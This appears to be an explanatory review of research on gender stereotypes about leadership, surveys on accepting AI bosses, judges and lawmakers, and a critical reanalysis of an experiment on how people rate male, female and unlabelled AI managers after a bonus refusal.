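# Gender Stereotypes and AI in Charge: How People Judge AI Leaders, and Whether AI Evaluation Reinforces or Reduces Gender Bias

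## Stereotypes about leaders and about machines

Researchers study how people judge an AI system that manages, evaluates or governs them, depending on whether it seems male or female. They also study how AI systems rate men and women when screening job applications or scoring people's work. Existing beliefs about women, men and leadership are central to both topics. People apply these beliefs to machines, and the beliefs are also reflected in the records of past decisions that AI systems learn from.

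In this field, an AI manager is a system that people believe evaluates their work, hands out rewards or gives them directions, even if a person or a random draw actually makes the decision. A gender-coded AI is one whose name, pronoun, voice, face or body leads people to see it as male or female.

### What people expect of women, men and leaders

Psychologists have found that people judge one another largely on warmth (whether someone is kind and well-meaning) and competence (whether someone is able). Stereotypes of women and men differ on both. *Women at Work*, a review of research on workplace bias (Heilman, Caleo and Manzi, 2023), uses the related terms communion and agency. People see women as more communal (concerned for others) and men as more agentic (driven to take charge and get things done). Communion is nearly the same as warmth, but agency is broader than competence because it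 also includes assertiveness and dominance.

Women often have to trade perceived warmth against perceived competence. *When Professionals Become Mothers, Warmth Doesn't Cut the Ice* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2004) reports a study of 122 college students in which working women who became mothers were seen as warmer but less competent, while working men who became fathers were seen as warmer and no less competent.

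People's stereotype of women is on the whole more favourable than their stereotype of men, but it puts women at a disadvantage when a job seems to call for traits associated with men. *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (Eagly and Karau, 2002) traces prejudice against women leaders to a mismatch between what people expect of women and what they expect of leaders. This prejudice leads people to see women as less promising candidates for leadership and, when a woman does what the role requires, to rate her conduct lower than they would rate the same conduct in a man.

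The lack-of-fit model, which the psychologist Madeline Heilman proposed in 1983, applies to any job that people think requires masculine traits. Evaluators who see a poor fit between a woman and such a job expect her to fail, and this expectation affects what they notice and remember, and how they interpret it. Heilman and colleagues stress that this is not inevitable. The expectation has the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous because the criteria are vague, the record is mixed, or nobody can tell who on a team did the work. It has less influence when evaluators have specific, relevant evidence of competence.

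Stereotypes also carry rules about conduct. Heilman (2001), in *Description and Prescription*, calls these rules "shoulds" and "should nots", and for women the "should nots" include much of the agentic behaviour that people admire in men. People may therefore respect the ability of a woman who plainly succeeds in a masculine job, but like her less. The best-known case is Ann Hopkins, who had billed more hours than any other candidate for partnership at a large accounting firm and had brought in $25 million of business. The firm turned her down, and she was told that she was "too macho" and needed "a course at charm school". *Behind Closed Doors* (2026) adds the stereotype of women as uncommunal, which would help explain why people also distrust successful women.

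All of this assumes that people picture leaders as masculine. Koenig, Eagly and colleagues (2011), in *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?*, tested the assumption in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which covered three research designs:

- In the oldest design, which dates from 1973, separate groups rate men, women or managers on the same long list of traits, and researchers correlate the resulting profiles. The profile of leaders correlated 0.62 with that of men and 0.25 with that of women, where 1 would mean identical.
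- Other studies have participants rate a leader on one scale of agentic traits and another of communal traits. Agency came out ahead by 1.55 standard deviations, a very large gap. A correction for studies that may have gone unpublished brings it down to 1.15.
- A smaller group of studies has participants place occupations on a single line from feminine to masculine. Leadership jobs fell about 0.9 standard deviations to the masculine side of the midpoint, though head librarians landed on the feminine side.

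The stereotype of leaders as masculine was weaker in more recent studies across all three designs. In the first design, the resemblance between leaders and women grew, while the resemblance between leaders and men stayed the same. The growth is clear only after adjusting for differences between the studies, such as the age of their participants. People seem to have added some feminine traits to their idea of a leader without removing masculine ones. The stereotype also varied with the participants' gender and the leader's field. The correlation between women and leaders was 0.11 among male participants and 0.37 among female participants, and participants saw leaders in education as much less masculine than leaders in business or politics.

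Stereotypes of women have also changed, but unevenly. Heilman and colleagues cite an analysis of American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 in which the perceived difference between men and women had faded for competence but hardly changed for agency. Someone with these beliefs could consider a woman as capable as a man and still find it out of character when she gives orders.

### Bad news from a female manager

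Suppose an AI manager, referred to as "she" in the instructions, tells a worker that someone else got the bonus. If people treat her as they treat women, the theories make fairly definite predictions.

On the warmth and competence account, people see a female-coded manager as warmer but less competent than a male-coded one. If she refuses the bonus, she loses her advantage in warmth and has less of a reputation for competence to fall back on. Role congruity theory predicts that people will judge her less favourably than the male-coded manager even before she decides anything. It predicts a wider gap after the refusal, because withholding a reward is an exercise of authority, which people accept more readily from a man. Granting the bonus should cause much less friction, because generosity fits the female stereotype.

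The lack-of-fit model predicts a similar result for a different reason. A worker who is refused a bonus has to decide whether the refusal was deserved. If the manager gives no reasons, the evidence is highly ambiguous, and a worker who expects a woman to be less competent can easily conclude that she made a mistake. Convincing evidence of her ability should therefore shrink the gap between reactions to female and male managers. Such evidence may help less against stereotypes about how women should behave, because a highly competent woman who refuses a bonus is still doing something women are expected not to do, and workers may like her less even as they respect her more.

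A large experiment supported the central prediction for human managers. Abel (2019), in *Do Workers Discriminate against Female Bosses?*, hired 2,700 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe receipts for what they believed was a real firm. Each worker had a fictitious remote manager with a randomly chosen male or female name. Partway through, the manager told some workers whether their work was above or below average.

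In Abel's study, praise had little effect. Criticism lowered job satisfaction, and by 70% more when the critic had a woman's name. Criticism from women also doubled the share of workers who had no interest in working for the firm again. Male and female workers reacted alike in this respect, but only the men judged identical criticism to be less accurate when it came from a woman. When Abel asked workers what they expected of managers, they were about three times as likely to associate praise with women as with men, and about twice as likely to associate criticism with men as with women. This fits the idea that a woman who criticises violates an expectation. However, workers tried just as hard whoever had criticised them, and among workers in their twenties the critic's gender made no difference.

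These workers never saw or heard their manager. They had only a name and a few lines of text, as many people do when they deal with an AI.

### Computers as social actors

Whether the predictions apply to software depends on whether people treat software as a social being. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people do. They described people's dealings with computers and television as "fundamentally social and natural" and claimed that neither education nor careful thought ends the habit. According to this idea, which became known as "computers are social actors", people apply to computers the rules and prejudices they apply to each other, even though they know that a computer has no feelings or intentions.

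Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested the idea with gender. They had 40 participants use talking computers whose voice was the only hint of gender. They tested for three stereotypes and found all three. For instance, participants rated a female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and a male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about technology. According to *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a later book by Nass, participants said afterwards that it would be ludicrous to assign a gender to a computer, and all of them denied holding gender stereotypes. If that is right, researchers can't rely on asking people whether a machine's gender matters to them, and have to vary the gender and compare the ratings instead.

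That broad claim rests on only forty people, and a newer version of the experiment did not support it. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024), 85 American students learned facts about the same two subjects from a "TutorBot" with a modern synthetic voice, which was female for one subject and male for the other. The voice's gender had no significant effect on what they remembered or on how competent, knowledgeable, helpful or likeable they found the tutor.

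Students still applied one human prejudice to the machine, so this result does not show that people have stopped treating machines socially. Those who heard a Spanish-accented voice rated the tutor as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful than those who heard an American one. The result is not strong evidence that the gender stereotype has gone, either. The competence ratings leaned towards the old pattern, with the female voice doing relatively better on love and relationships, but a lean of that size would occur by chance about one time in nine. The sample was also young and mostly female. Jones and Zellou themselves cite a 2020 experiment in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one.

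People still assign a gender to a machine that is given none. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, cite research documenting a male default, in which people assume an artificial agent is male unless something marks it as female. *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a paper on the gender of voice assistants, also cites evidence that people hear a man or a woman even in a deliberately ambiguous voice. An experiment that compares an AI manager called "she" with one called "it" may therefore be comparing a female manager with one that many participants imagine as a man.

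### The case for exempting machines

One could reasonably argue that rules about how women should behave should not apply to an AI manager, because a program with a female pronoun or synthetic voice is still not a woman and has no gender role to violate.

Research on human bias lends this argument some support. Heilman and colleagues report that people penalise women for assertive or ambitious behaviour because they read it as a sign of character, and that the penalty shrinks when external circumstances explain the behaviour. For example, women who gain power by accident meet less hostility than women who sought it. A program that refuses a bonus is an extreme case, because most people would attribute the refusal to its design or data rather than to a cold personality.

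The argument is weaker against the lack-of-fit account, which assumes only that people habitually associate female names and voices with less ability in certain kinds of work. They could do the same with a machine that has a female name or voice, even if they don't think it has broken a rule or has a bad character.

Some evidence about machines also suggests that they are at least partly exempt from gender stereotypes. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) note in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* that around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice, but people do not always regard these assistants as female. Some see them as neutral or as a category of their own. Han and colleagues cite work in which gender stereotypes often did not appear when gender cues were weak, as with a text-only chatbot. Whether a stereotype applies to an AI manager may therefore depend on how strongly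 its design suggests a man or a woman. In the experiments on AI managers, the cues range from a single pronoun to a full face.

### How researchers measure bias

Under the same theories, using AI to evaluate people could either reduce gender bias or reinforce it. Heilman and colleagues advise employers to set their criteria in advance, weight them the same way for everybody and prefer concrete results to impressions. A scoring program can do this more consistently than a tired manager. But a program that learns from past evaluations also learns any bias in them, so researchers have to measure which effect is larger.

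A randomised experiment randomly assigns people to versions of a situation, so that other differences between the groups average out. Researchers often look for an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. If people rate a male-coded manager 7 out of 10 after a reward and 5 after a refusal, and a female-coded manager 7 and 4, the refusal lowers the first manager's rating by two points and the second's by three, so the interaction is one point. Abel's finding about criticism has this form. Interactions are hard to detect because measuring a difference between two differences as precisely as a single difference takes about four times as many participants. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

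A résumé audit gives an evaluator, either a person or a program, matched applications that differ only in a signal of gender, usually the first name. If 300 of 1,000 applications with men's names lead to an interview and only 240 of 1,000 otherwise identical ones with women's names do, the difference in names accounts for the gap of six percentage points. Heilman and colleagues describe an audit in which high-achieving women got fewer callbacks for a technical job than high-achieving men. Abel repeats a long-standing objection that names also suggest things about a person other than what the researcher intends to signal.

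The selection-rate ratio is one group's success rate divided by another's. In the audit above it is 24% divided by 30%, or 0.8, and equal treatment would give 1. Researchers can also calculate it for real applicants without an experiment, but those applicants are not matched. If an employer hires 10 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.5, but researchers cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the employer was biased or the two groups had different qualifications.

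## What surveys say about women, men and AI in charge

Pollsters have asked Americans since 1953 whether they would rather work for a man or a woman. Questions about AI bosses and AI politicians are much newer. These surveys cover far more people than experiments do, but small changes in wording can produce very different answers.

### Women and men as leaders

The broadest international measure is the Reykjavík Index for Leadership, which the research company Verian publishes with the Reykjavík Global Forum, a yearly meeting of women leaders. Verian asks about 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in each country whether "men or women are better suited to leadership positions" in each of 23 sectors, such as education and engineering. A country's score is the percentage of people who answer "both equally", averaged over the 23 sectors and excluding anyone who doesn't know (Verian, *The Reykjavík Index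 for Leadership*, 2025). The score for the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, is a simple average of its members' scores, so Canada counts as much as the United States.

The G7 score was 72 in 2018 and 73 from 2019 to 2021. It then fell to 68 in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Cox (2026), in *The Backlash Against Powerful Women is Running Out of Steam*, reports that it reached 69 in November 2026, its first rise since 2019. This is weak evidence for the title's claim, because with samples of this size, chance alone could easily move the average by one point, though it could hardly explain the earlier fall of five. Scores for individual countries vary more. Japan's fell seven points in 2024 and, according to Verian, regained four a year later. *Trust in Women Leaders Has Fallen to An All-Time Low*, from The Persistent, gives 2025 scores of 70 for the United Kingdom, 65 for the United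 States and 60 for Germany, all lower than in 2024.

Women score higher than men. In the 2023–24 edition, Verian put the G7 score at 73 among women and 66 among men. Young people score lower than their parents' generation in every G7 country except Italy. In Canada and Germany, the gap between 18-to-34-year-olds and 55-to-65-year-olds was ten points in 2024. Young German men scored 53, the lowest of any group in Germany, and young German women scored only 59.

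Verian treats any score below 100 as a sign of prejudice, but that prejudice can be against either sex. Someone who thinks women make better leaders lowers the score as much as someone who prefers men. In the 2024 survey, 35% of people in the G7 thought men were better suited to lead in defence and policing, while 7% thought women were. In healthcare, 28% chose women and 5% chose men. Some of the young women with low scores may therefore favour women, and the index can't distinguish them from those who favour men.

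A second question in the same survey is easier to interpret. In 2020, 62% of Americans said they were or would be "very comfortable" with a woman as head of government. By September and October 2024, shortly before Kamala Harris lost the presidential election, that share had fallen to 47%. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more skeptical that a woman will be president* (2026) found a similar loss of confidence. In July 2026, 37% of Americans thought it unlikely that the country would elect a woman in their lifetime, up from 26% in 2023. However, these respondents were predicting how other people would vote, so even those who would gladly vote for a woman could give this answer.

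The polling company Gallup has a much longer record. Gallup asks people to imagine they are taking a new job, then asks, "would you prefer to work for a man or a woman?" (CNNMoney, *More people prefer a male boss*). In 1953, 66% chose a man and 5% a woman (Newport and Wilke, 2013, *Americans Still Prefer a Male Boss*). In November 2017, when Gallup interviewed 1,028 adults by telephone, 23% chose a man, 21% a woman and 55% said it made no difference. The interviews took place about a month after the first accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, which may have put some people off male bosses. But the move towards indifference seems to have lasted. In a later survey of 5,837 American adults, two-thirds had no preference (Becker's Hospital Review, *A rising preference for female leadership*).

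Survey evidence is mixed on whether men are more prejudiced than women. Gallup found in 2017 that 68% of men but only 44% of women said a boss's gender made no difference. Women were more likely than men to want a female boss (28% against 13%), but also more likely to want a male one (27% against 19%), as they had been since 1982. On the Reykjavík Index, by contrast, women more often treat the sexes as equal.

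Differences between the two questions could explain this. Verian asks who is suited to lead, while Gallup asks whom people would like to work for, so Gallup's answers may draw more on personal experience. Verian also offers "both equally" as an answer, while Gallup's respondents have to volunteer that they don't mind. Men may have been readier to volunteer this because they care less, or because they were more anxious to sound fair to an interviewer.

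### An AI as the boss

Most Americans say they would not take a job with an AI boss, and women are about as willing as men to take one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from March 2026. Interviewers asked whether they would take a job in which their immediate boss was "an AI program that assigned your tasks and set your schedule". Eighty percent were unwilling and 15% were willing. The willing share was 15% among men and 14% among women.

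The tiny gap is odd, because men and women in the same poll differed much more about AI in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, 42% of men and 26% of women expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 32% of men and 44% of women were very concerned about AI. Other surveys have found the same difference. Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 5,000 American adults, found that both sexes had low trust in AI and that women trusted it less than men did. Women more often associated AI with worry, and men with curiosity. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that men were more positive about AI in all nine countries covered by another survey.

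So a person's general feelings about AI are a poor guide to whether they would take orders from it. Most men who expect AI to improve their lives evidently expect it to help as a tool. Similarly, in a Workday survey of 3,000 business leaders, 75% were comfortable working alongside AI agents but only 30% were comfortable taking orders from one, according to ASIS International's *You're Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers*.

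British employees look more open to the idea, partly because the question was softer. Workplace Insight's *Third of people think AI would do a better job* reports a poll of 600 full-time employees for Careerminds UK, a careers firm. Of these, 37% thought that replacing their line manager with an AI would make them more productive, and 26% thought it would make them less so. But 74% wanted performance feedback from a human manager, and only 14% preferred an AI. Nearly equal shares of men (37.3%) and women (35.8%) expected to be more productive. Men were somewhat more willing than women to take feedback from an AI (16.6% to 10.9%), a gap near the limit of what chance could produce in a sample of 600. The gap by seniority was far larger, with 64% of directors and above expecting a gain in productivity, compared with 26% of entry-level staff.

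Fortune's *Gen Z wants boss to be replaced by AI* describes a survey of 2,000 young Americans, most of whom expected an AI boss to be nicer, fairer and more neutral than a human one. Some gave the reason that it "won't hit on me". The wider public is less convinced that AI is neutral. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a spring 2026 poll of 1,099 American adult citizens, 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 56% trusted it not much or not at all.

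### An AI as judge or lawmaker

People are also reluctant to let an AI decide legal matters alone. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 American adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. More would let it assist, 26% with parole decisions and 34% with hiring.

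Yet in The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict*, nearly half of Americans said they would prefer an AI judge to a human one if they were in court. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the surveys offered different choices. Harris had people choose between a machine and a court system that eight in ten of them considered biased. The Rutgers researchers offered a compromise that many people chose, in which an AI advises and a person decides.

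Men may be more wary than women of AI in court, the reverse of the usual pattern. In a survey by Rev, a transcription company with customers in the legal profession, 65% of men and 56% of women worried about AI making mistakes in court, while 60% of men and 51% of women worried about hidden bias. This is a single survey, and Rev has a commercial interest in the subject.

In late 2025, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked likely American voters aged 18 to 39 about giving AI political power. The question, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), began "If AI continues to improve" and described a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system decide most public policy. Forty-one percent were in favour and, according to Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025), 49%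 were against. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* puts support at 46% among men and lower among women. If the sample had equal numbers of each, support among women was about 36%. That gap of roughly ten points is much wider than the one over AI supervisors, but the poll excluded older people, who might have answered differently.

Support for AI in government predates the current generation of AI. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of 2,500 adults surveyed in seven European countries would have preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms survey shows* (2021) reports that more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported replacing members of parliament with AI, but 69% of people of all ages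 in the United Kingdom opposed it.

A British poll from late 2025 had a very different result. For The Spectator, a political magazine, Merlin Strategy asked 2,000 adults whether AI or Keir Starmer, then prime minister, would "do a better job of running the country". Starmer won by 51% to 49%. A simpler explanation than British people warming to AI since 2021 is that many of them were voting against Starmer, though attitudes to AI may have changed too. The two figures add up to 100%, so they don't show how many people wanted neither.

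That seems to be the only poll that has compared an AI leader with a named man, and there appears to be none with a named woman. The closest is YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a July 2026 poll of 1,110 American adult citizens, which compares how well AI and various public figures think, not how well they lead. In that poll, 45% said AI was better at thinking than Kamala Harris and 22% said worse, a margin of 23 points. The margin was 24 points for JD Vance, 33 for Donald Trump and 10 for Barack Obama. Harris's margin is within the range of the men's, but the poll can't separate any effect of her gender from the effects of her party and record.

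The survey questions refer to "an AI program" or "an advanced AI system", with no name, pronoun or voice to indicate a gender. If people tend to imagine a machine with no stated gender as male, as research that Han and colleagues cite suggests, many respondents may have been accepting or rejecting a male AI without realizing it.

### AI as a masculine skill

People may also see AI skills as masculine or feminine. The Capgemini Research Institute, part of a technology consultancy, surveyed 2,750 senior leaders in 11 countries. According to SightsIn Plus' *Leadership Equality at Risk as AI Perceived as Masculine* (2025), nearly half of the men saw skills such as AI, automation, innovation and data analysis as "inherently masculine". Most of the women saw them as neutral, and over a third of the women called innovation inherently feminine.

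Across the whole sample, 77% of the leaders believed that women are as effective as men in leadership roles. Men were only slightly more likely than women to count AI skills among their personal strengths (47% against 45%). But three-quarters of the leaders considered AI skills essential for getting ahead. If they are right, a job that used to seem neutral could come to seem masculine as AI becomes a bigger part of it, and the lack-of-fit model predicts that evaluators will expect women to do badly in such a job.

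Women may already have fewer chances to disprove gender stereotypes. The Shorenstein Center found that employed women were less likely than men to report access to AI training, mentoring or encouragement to use AI at work. In the news articles its researchers analysed, headlines about AI named men 14.6 times as often as women.

Using AI could count against a woman. When someone says an AI helped with good work, the evaluator has to guess how much of it the person did. According to Heilman and colleagues, low expectations of women affect judgments most when it is unclear who did the work. An evaluator who considers AI a masculine skill might therefore assume that a man directed the software well but that a woman relied on it.

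Capgemini's survey can't test whether women are penalized more than men for using AI, because it covers opinions about skills and not ratings of actual people. An experiment could test this by showing evaluators identical work and randomly varying the worker's name and whether AI use is mentioned. If women face an extra penalty, mentioning AI would lower their competence ratings more than men's (an interaction effect). An equal drop for both sexes would indicate prejudice against AI users in general.

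### Why stated attitudes may mislead

People adjust their survey answers towards what they think is respectable, which researchers call social desirability bias. Few people want to tell a stranger that they would not work for a woman, so a rise in the number of Americans with no preference about their boss's gender could mean that prejudice has faded, that people have become more embarrassed to admit it, or both. The bias probably matters less for questions about AI, because people don't have to feel ashamed of refusing a robot supervisor, though it could return if the robot had a woman's name.

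A list experiment is one way to measure views that people may not admit to. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and give one group a list of things that might anger people, such as rising petrol prices. The other group gets the same list plus one more item, such as a woman becoming president. Respondents report how many items make them angry but not which ones, so nobody has to admit that a woman president would anger them. If the first group averages 2.00 items and the second 2.26, the extra item must have angered about 26% of the second group.

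Using an indirect survey method, Streb and colleagues (2008) estimated that about 26% of people in the United States were angry or upset at the prospect of a female president, while around 10% admit to it when asked directly. On those figures, an ordinary poll would miss more than half of the people who feel this way.

In list experiments, people in a hurry tend to pick a number that looks reasonable, and they pick a higher one when the list is longer, which inflates the estimate. Some researchers avoid this by giving everyone a list of the same length, drawn at random from a larger pool. The estimates are also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, compared with three for a direct question put to 1,000 people.

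Pollsters sometimes ask about other people instead. The Independent's *Young voters want more women to hold political office* (2025) reports that in October 2025 nearly one in five American voters said that they or someone close to them would not vote for a woman as president. This wording makes the admission easier, but the result is a poor measure of how many voters would refuse. If only 2% of voters would refuse, and each respondent thought of ten friends and relatives as well as themselves, about 20% of respondents would have at least one refuser in mind. People also tend to overestimate how prejudiced others are, which raises the figure further.

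People's honest answers to hypothetical questions may not predict their behaviour well. In the Shorenstein Center report, more women than men said they had never used AI, yet desktop browsing records showed no significant difference. If people can misreport their past behaviour, their predictions of how they would respond to an AI boss they have never had deserve even less confidence.

Experience seems to affect whether people prefer a male or female boss. In Gallup's 2017 poll, employees with a female boss preferred a woman to a man by 31% to 18%, and those with a male boss preferred a man by 27% to 11%. Some had presumably chosen jobs with a boss of the gender they preferred, but others may have changed their minds after working for one. Hardly anyone surveyed about AI supervisors has had one, so respondents have to imagine what it would be like, including whether it would explain its decisions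 and whether a person could overrule it.

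## An experiment with male, female and unlabelled AI managers

Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, ran an experiment with 556 American adults to test how people judge an AI manager after it refuses them something. Participants dealt with a manager for a few minutes, rather than imagining one, and then said what they thought of it. The researchers concluded that, after a refusal, people judge female AI managers most harshly.

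Hao Cui and Taha Yasseri of Trinity College Dublin first posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in March 2026. In between, they presented a three-page version at a conference, titled *Female Managers Are Judged More Harshly Even When They Are AI* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025).

### The puzzle and the award

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 37.5. Women and men each made up a little under half of the sample, and 2.9% identified as non-binary or another gender. Participants first rated managers of different types and genders from 0 to 10 on fairness, trustworthiness and competence, and on how willing they would be to work with each.

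They then solved a problem alone and joined a team of three for a puzzle called "Find the Robber". The instructions described each team's manager as either a human or an AI, and as male, female or neither, making six kinds of manager. Participants learned that the manager would choose the team's best player, considering things like problem-solving and communication, and that this player would get an extra £0.50.

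Cui and Yasseri had the winner picked at random, so no manager judged anybody. This is the best feature of the design, because it means that winners and losers had played equally well on average, and that a refusal from a female manager was no less deserved than one from a male manager. If the ratings of two managers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference has to come from the labels.

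A random choice also gives losers good reason to complain. Someone who did most of the work and saw a teammate take the prize is right to call the decision unfair and to doubt the manager's competence. In this experiment, a low rating is therefore evidence of bias only if it differs from the ratings of other managers who made equally arbitrary decisions.

After the announcement, participants rated their own manager on the same four scales. They also scored their own and each teammate's contribution to the teamwork, again from 0 to 10. Cui and Yasseri calculated a contribution score by subtracting the average of the two teammates' scores from the participant's own. Someone who gave herself 8 and her teammates 5 and 7 would have a contribution score of +2, meaning she thought she had contributed more than her teammates had on average.

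### How Cui and Yasseri analysed the ratings

The researchers used a regression, which estimates how a rating varies with one factor while holding the others constant. They ran it separately for women and men and for each of the four ratings. The factors were the participant's age, education, and earlier ratings of that type of manager (human or AI) and that gender of manager, plus the contribution score and every combination of manager and outcome.

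Six kinds of manager and two outcomes make twelve groups. The regression needs one of them as a baseline, and Cui and Yasseri chose people who had won under a male human manager. The figure for each of the other eleven groups is its difference from this baseline. The regression also has a separate effect of the contribution score for winners and losers under human and AI managers, so claiming a large share of the work can matter more for people who lost.

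### Ratings before and after the award

Before the task, participants gave every kind of manager an average fairness rating of around 7, rating managers of their own gender slightly higher. Those who expected male managers to be fair mostly expected the same of female managers (a correlation of 0.65), but participants' ratings of human managers had almost no relationship to their ratings of AI managers (0.10).

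Winning raised fairness ratings for all six kinds of manager. Women's ratings rose most for male AI managers, and men's rose most for male human managers. In both groups, ratings rose least for female human managers. Losing generally lowered the ratings, and the average fall was largest for female AI managers among both women and men.

The table gives the regression's estimates for fairness, in points on the 0-to-10 scale. They apply to someone who claimed to have contributed exactly as much as their teammates.

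| Manager | Women who won | Women who lost | Men who won | Men who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male human | 0 (baseline) | −1.64 | 0 (baseline) | −1.46 |
| Female human | −1.65 | −2.21 | −0.10 | −2.57 |
| Unlabelled human | −0.23 | −2.34 | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| Male AI | +0.60 | −1.33 | −0.64 | −1.36 |
| Female AI | −1.13 | −3.47 | −0.16 | −2.87 |
| Unlabelled AI | −0.41 | −3.60 | −1.07 | −2.00 |

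The estimates have standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) of between 0.8 and 1.1 points. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. No group of winners differed significantly from the baseline. Both women and men differed significantly from it when they lost under a female AI, an unlabelled AI or a female human, as did women who lost under an unlabelled human. Losers under a male manager, whether AI or human, did not differ significantly from the baseline.

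Among people who lost, those who thought they had done more than their share rated their manager as less fair. For each extra point on the contribution score, women who lost rated a human manager's fairness 0.75 points lower and an AI manager's 0.44 points lower. For men, the drops were 0.38 and 0.44 points. Cui and Yasseri suggest that women may expect more fairness and empathy from a human manager, and so feel more let down. Among winners, the contribution score made no significant difference.

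How far the female AI fell behind the female human therefore depended on the participant's contribution score. Among women who lost, the female AI was 1.3 points behind when the participant claimed an equal share of the work. The gap shrinks as the contribution score rises, because human managers lose more with each point, and disappears at about +4.

### Small groups and a shared baseline

A sample of 556 is respectable for an online experiment, but this design splits it into small groups. With six kinds of manager and one winner in each team of three, there are about 31 winners and 62 losers per manager. Analysing women and men separately halves those numbers. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the supplementary tables, the regressions appear to include only 246 women and 245 men, or roughly 14 winners and 27 losers of each sex for each manager.

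The baseline group therefore has about 14 men and 14 women. Women's fairness ratings still varied by around 2.8 points after the regression's adjustments, so an average of 14 women's ratings has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. If these women happened to rate their male manager unusually high for fairness, every other figure in the women's half of the table is too low by the amount their average was too high.

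The baseline also makes the figures easy to misread. The −3.47 for women who lost under a female AI manager compares them with women who won under a male human manager, so the two groups differ in the outcome, the manager's gender and whether the manager was human. Women who won under a female AI were 1.13 points below the baseline, so the other 2.34 points are the difference between winning and losing under a female AI.

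Cui and Yasseri suggest that education may soften people's reactions, but they base this on a misleading comparison with a leftover group of men. The size of the standard errors suggests that this group had only four or five members. Compared with it, men with a postgraduate degree gave fairness ratings 2.3 points higher, men with an undergraduate degree 1.8 points higher, and men with only secondary education 1.7 points higher. Postgraduates' ratings were just 0.7 points above those of men with only secondary education.

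### Female against male AI managers

The central claim is that losers judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones. SOHAM's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026), from the Trinity research centre that Cui and Yasseri belong to, describes participants as reacting more negatively to a female AI's refusal even when a male AI had made an identical decision.

Cui and Yasseri do not test that comparison directly. In their supplementary tables, losers under a female AI differ significantly from the baseline and losers under a male AI do not. This doesn't show that the two groups differ from each other, because two nearly equal estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold. For example, men who lost under a male human rated his competence 1.67 points below the baseline, which was significant, while men who lost under a male AI rated its competence 1.45 points below, which was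 not. A difference of about 0.2 points is not good evidence that men judge the two managers differently.

The revised paper adds a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the average change was the same for all six kinds of manager. Among men who lost, the average change differed between managers on all four ratings. But the test doesn't show which managers differed or whether gender was the reason. It could have given the same result if participants had ignored gender and simply judged AIs more harshly than humans.

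Subtraction gives the gap between the female and male AI and removes the problem of the shared baseline. Women who lost rated the female AI 2.1 points less fair than the male AI, and men who lost rated it 1.5 points less fair. The tables give no standard errors for these gaps, but the leftover variation in the ratings and the likely size of the groups imply about 0.77 for women and 0.66 for men. On that rough calculation, the gaps are 2.8 and 2.3 times their standard errors. A direct test would probably have been significant for both sexes, so the claim has stronger support than the published analysis suggests.

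The result is still not secure, even for fairness, where it is strongest. By the same calculation, the gaps in trustworthiness and competence are between 2 and 2.5 standard errors. The gaps in willingness to work with a similar manager, perhaps the rating that would matter most to an employer, are below 2 standard errors for both women and men. The four ratings also don't confirm one another independently, because someone who is annoyed with a manager will tend to give low marks on all four.

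The rough calculation also treats participants as independent. Cui and Yasseri assigned managers to teams, so two losers on the same team shared a puzzle, a conversation and a view of who won. If this made their ratings more alike, the true standard errors are somewhat larger. There are also fifteen possible pairs among the six managers. Comparing the female AI with the male AI is an obvious choice, but if the researchers chose that pair because it looked striking in the results, the evidence should meet a stricter standard.

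The small groups are also a problem. With a standard error of 0.77, a gap among women had to be at least 1.5 points to be significant. If the real gap were half a point, a study of this size would usually miss it, and any significant gap it did find would be at least three times too big. A later, larger experiment gives reason to suspect that something like this happened. SOHAM summarises it in the same newsletter, and gender hardly mattered when participants read about an AI manager in text. Cui and Yasseri have made their data public, so anyone can run the direct comparison properly.

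### Whether the refusal matters

If the gap among losers is real, people may resent a refusal more when it comes from a female AI, as role congruity theory would predict. Or participants might have rated the female AI lower whatever it decided. Separating these explanations requires an interaction test of whether the gap between the female and male AI is wider after a refusal than after an award. Cui and Yasseri do not report such a test.

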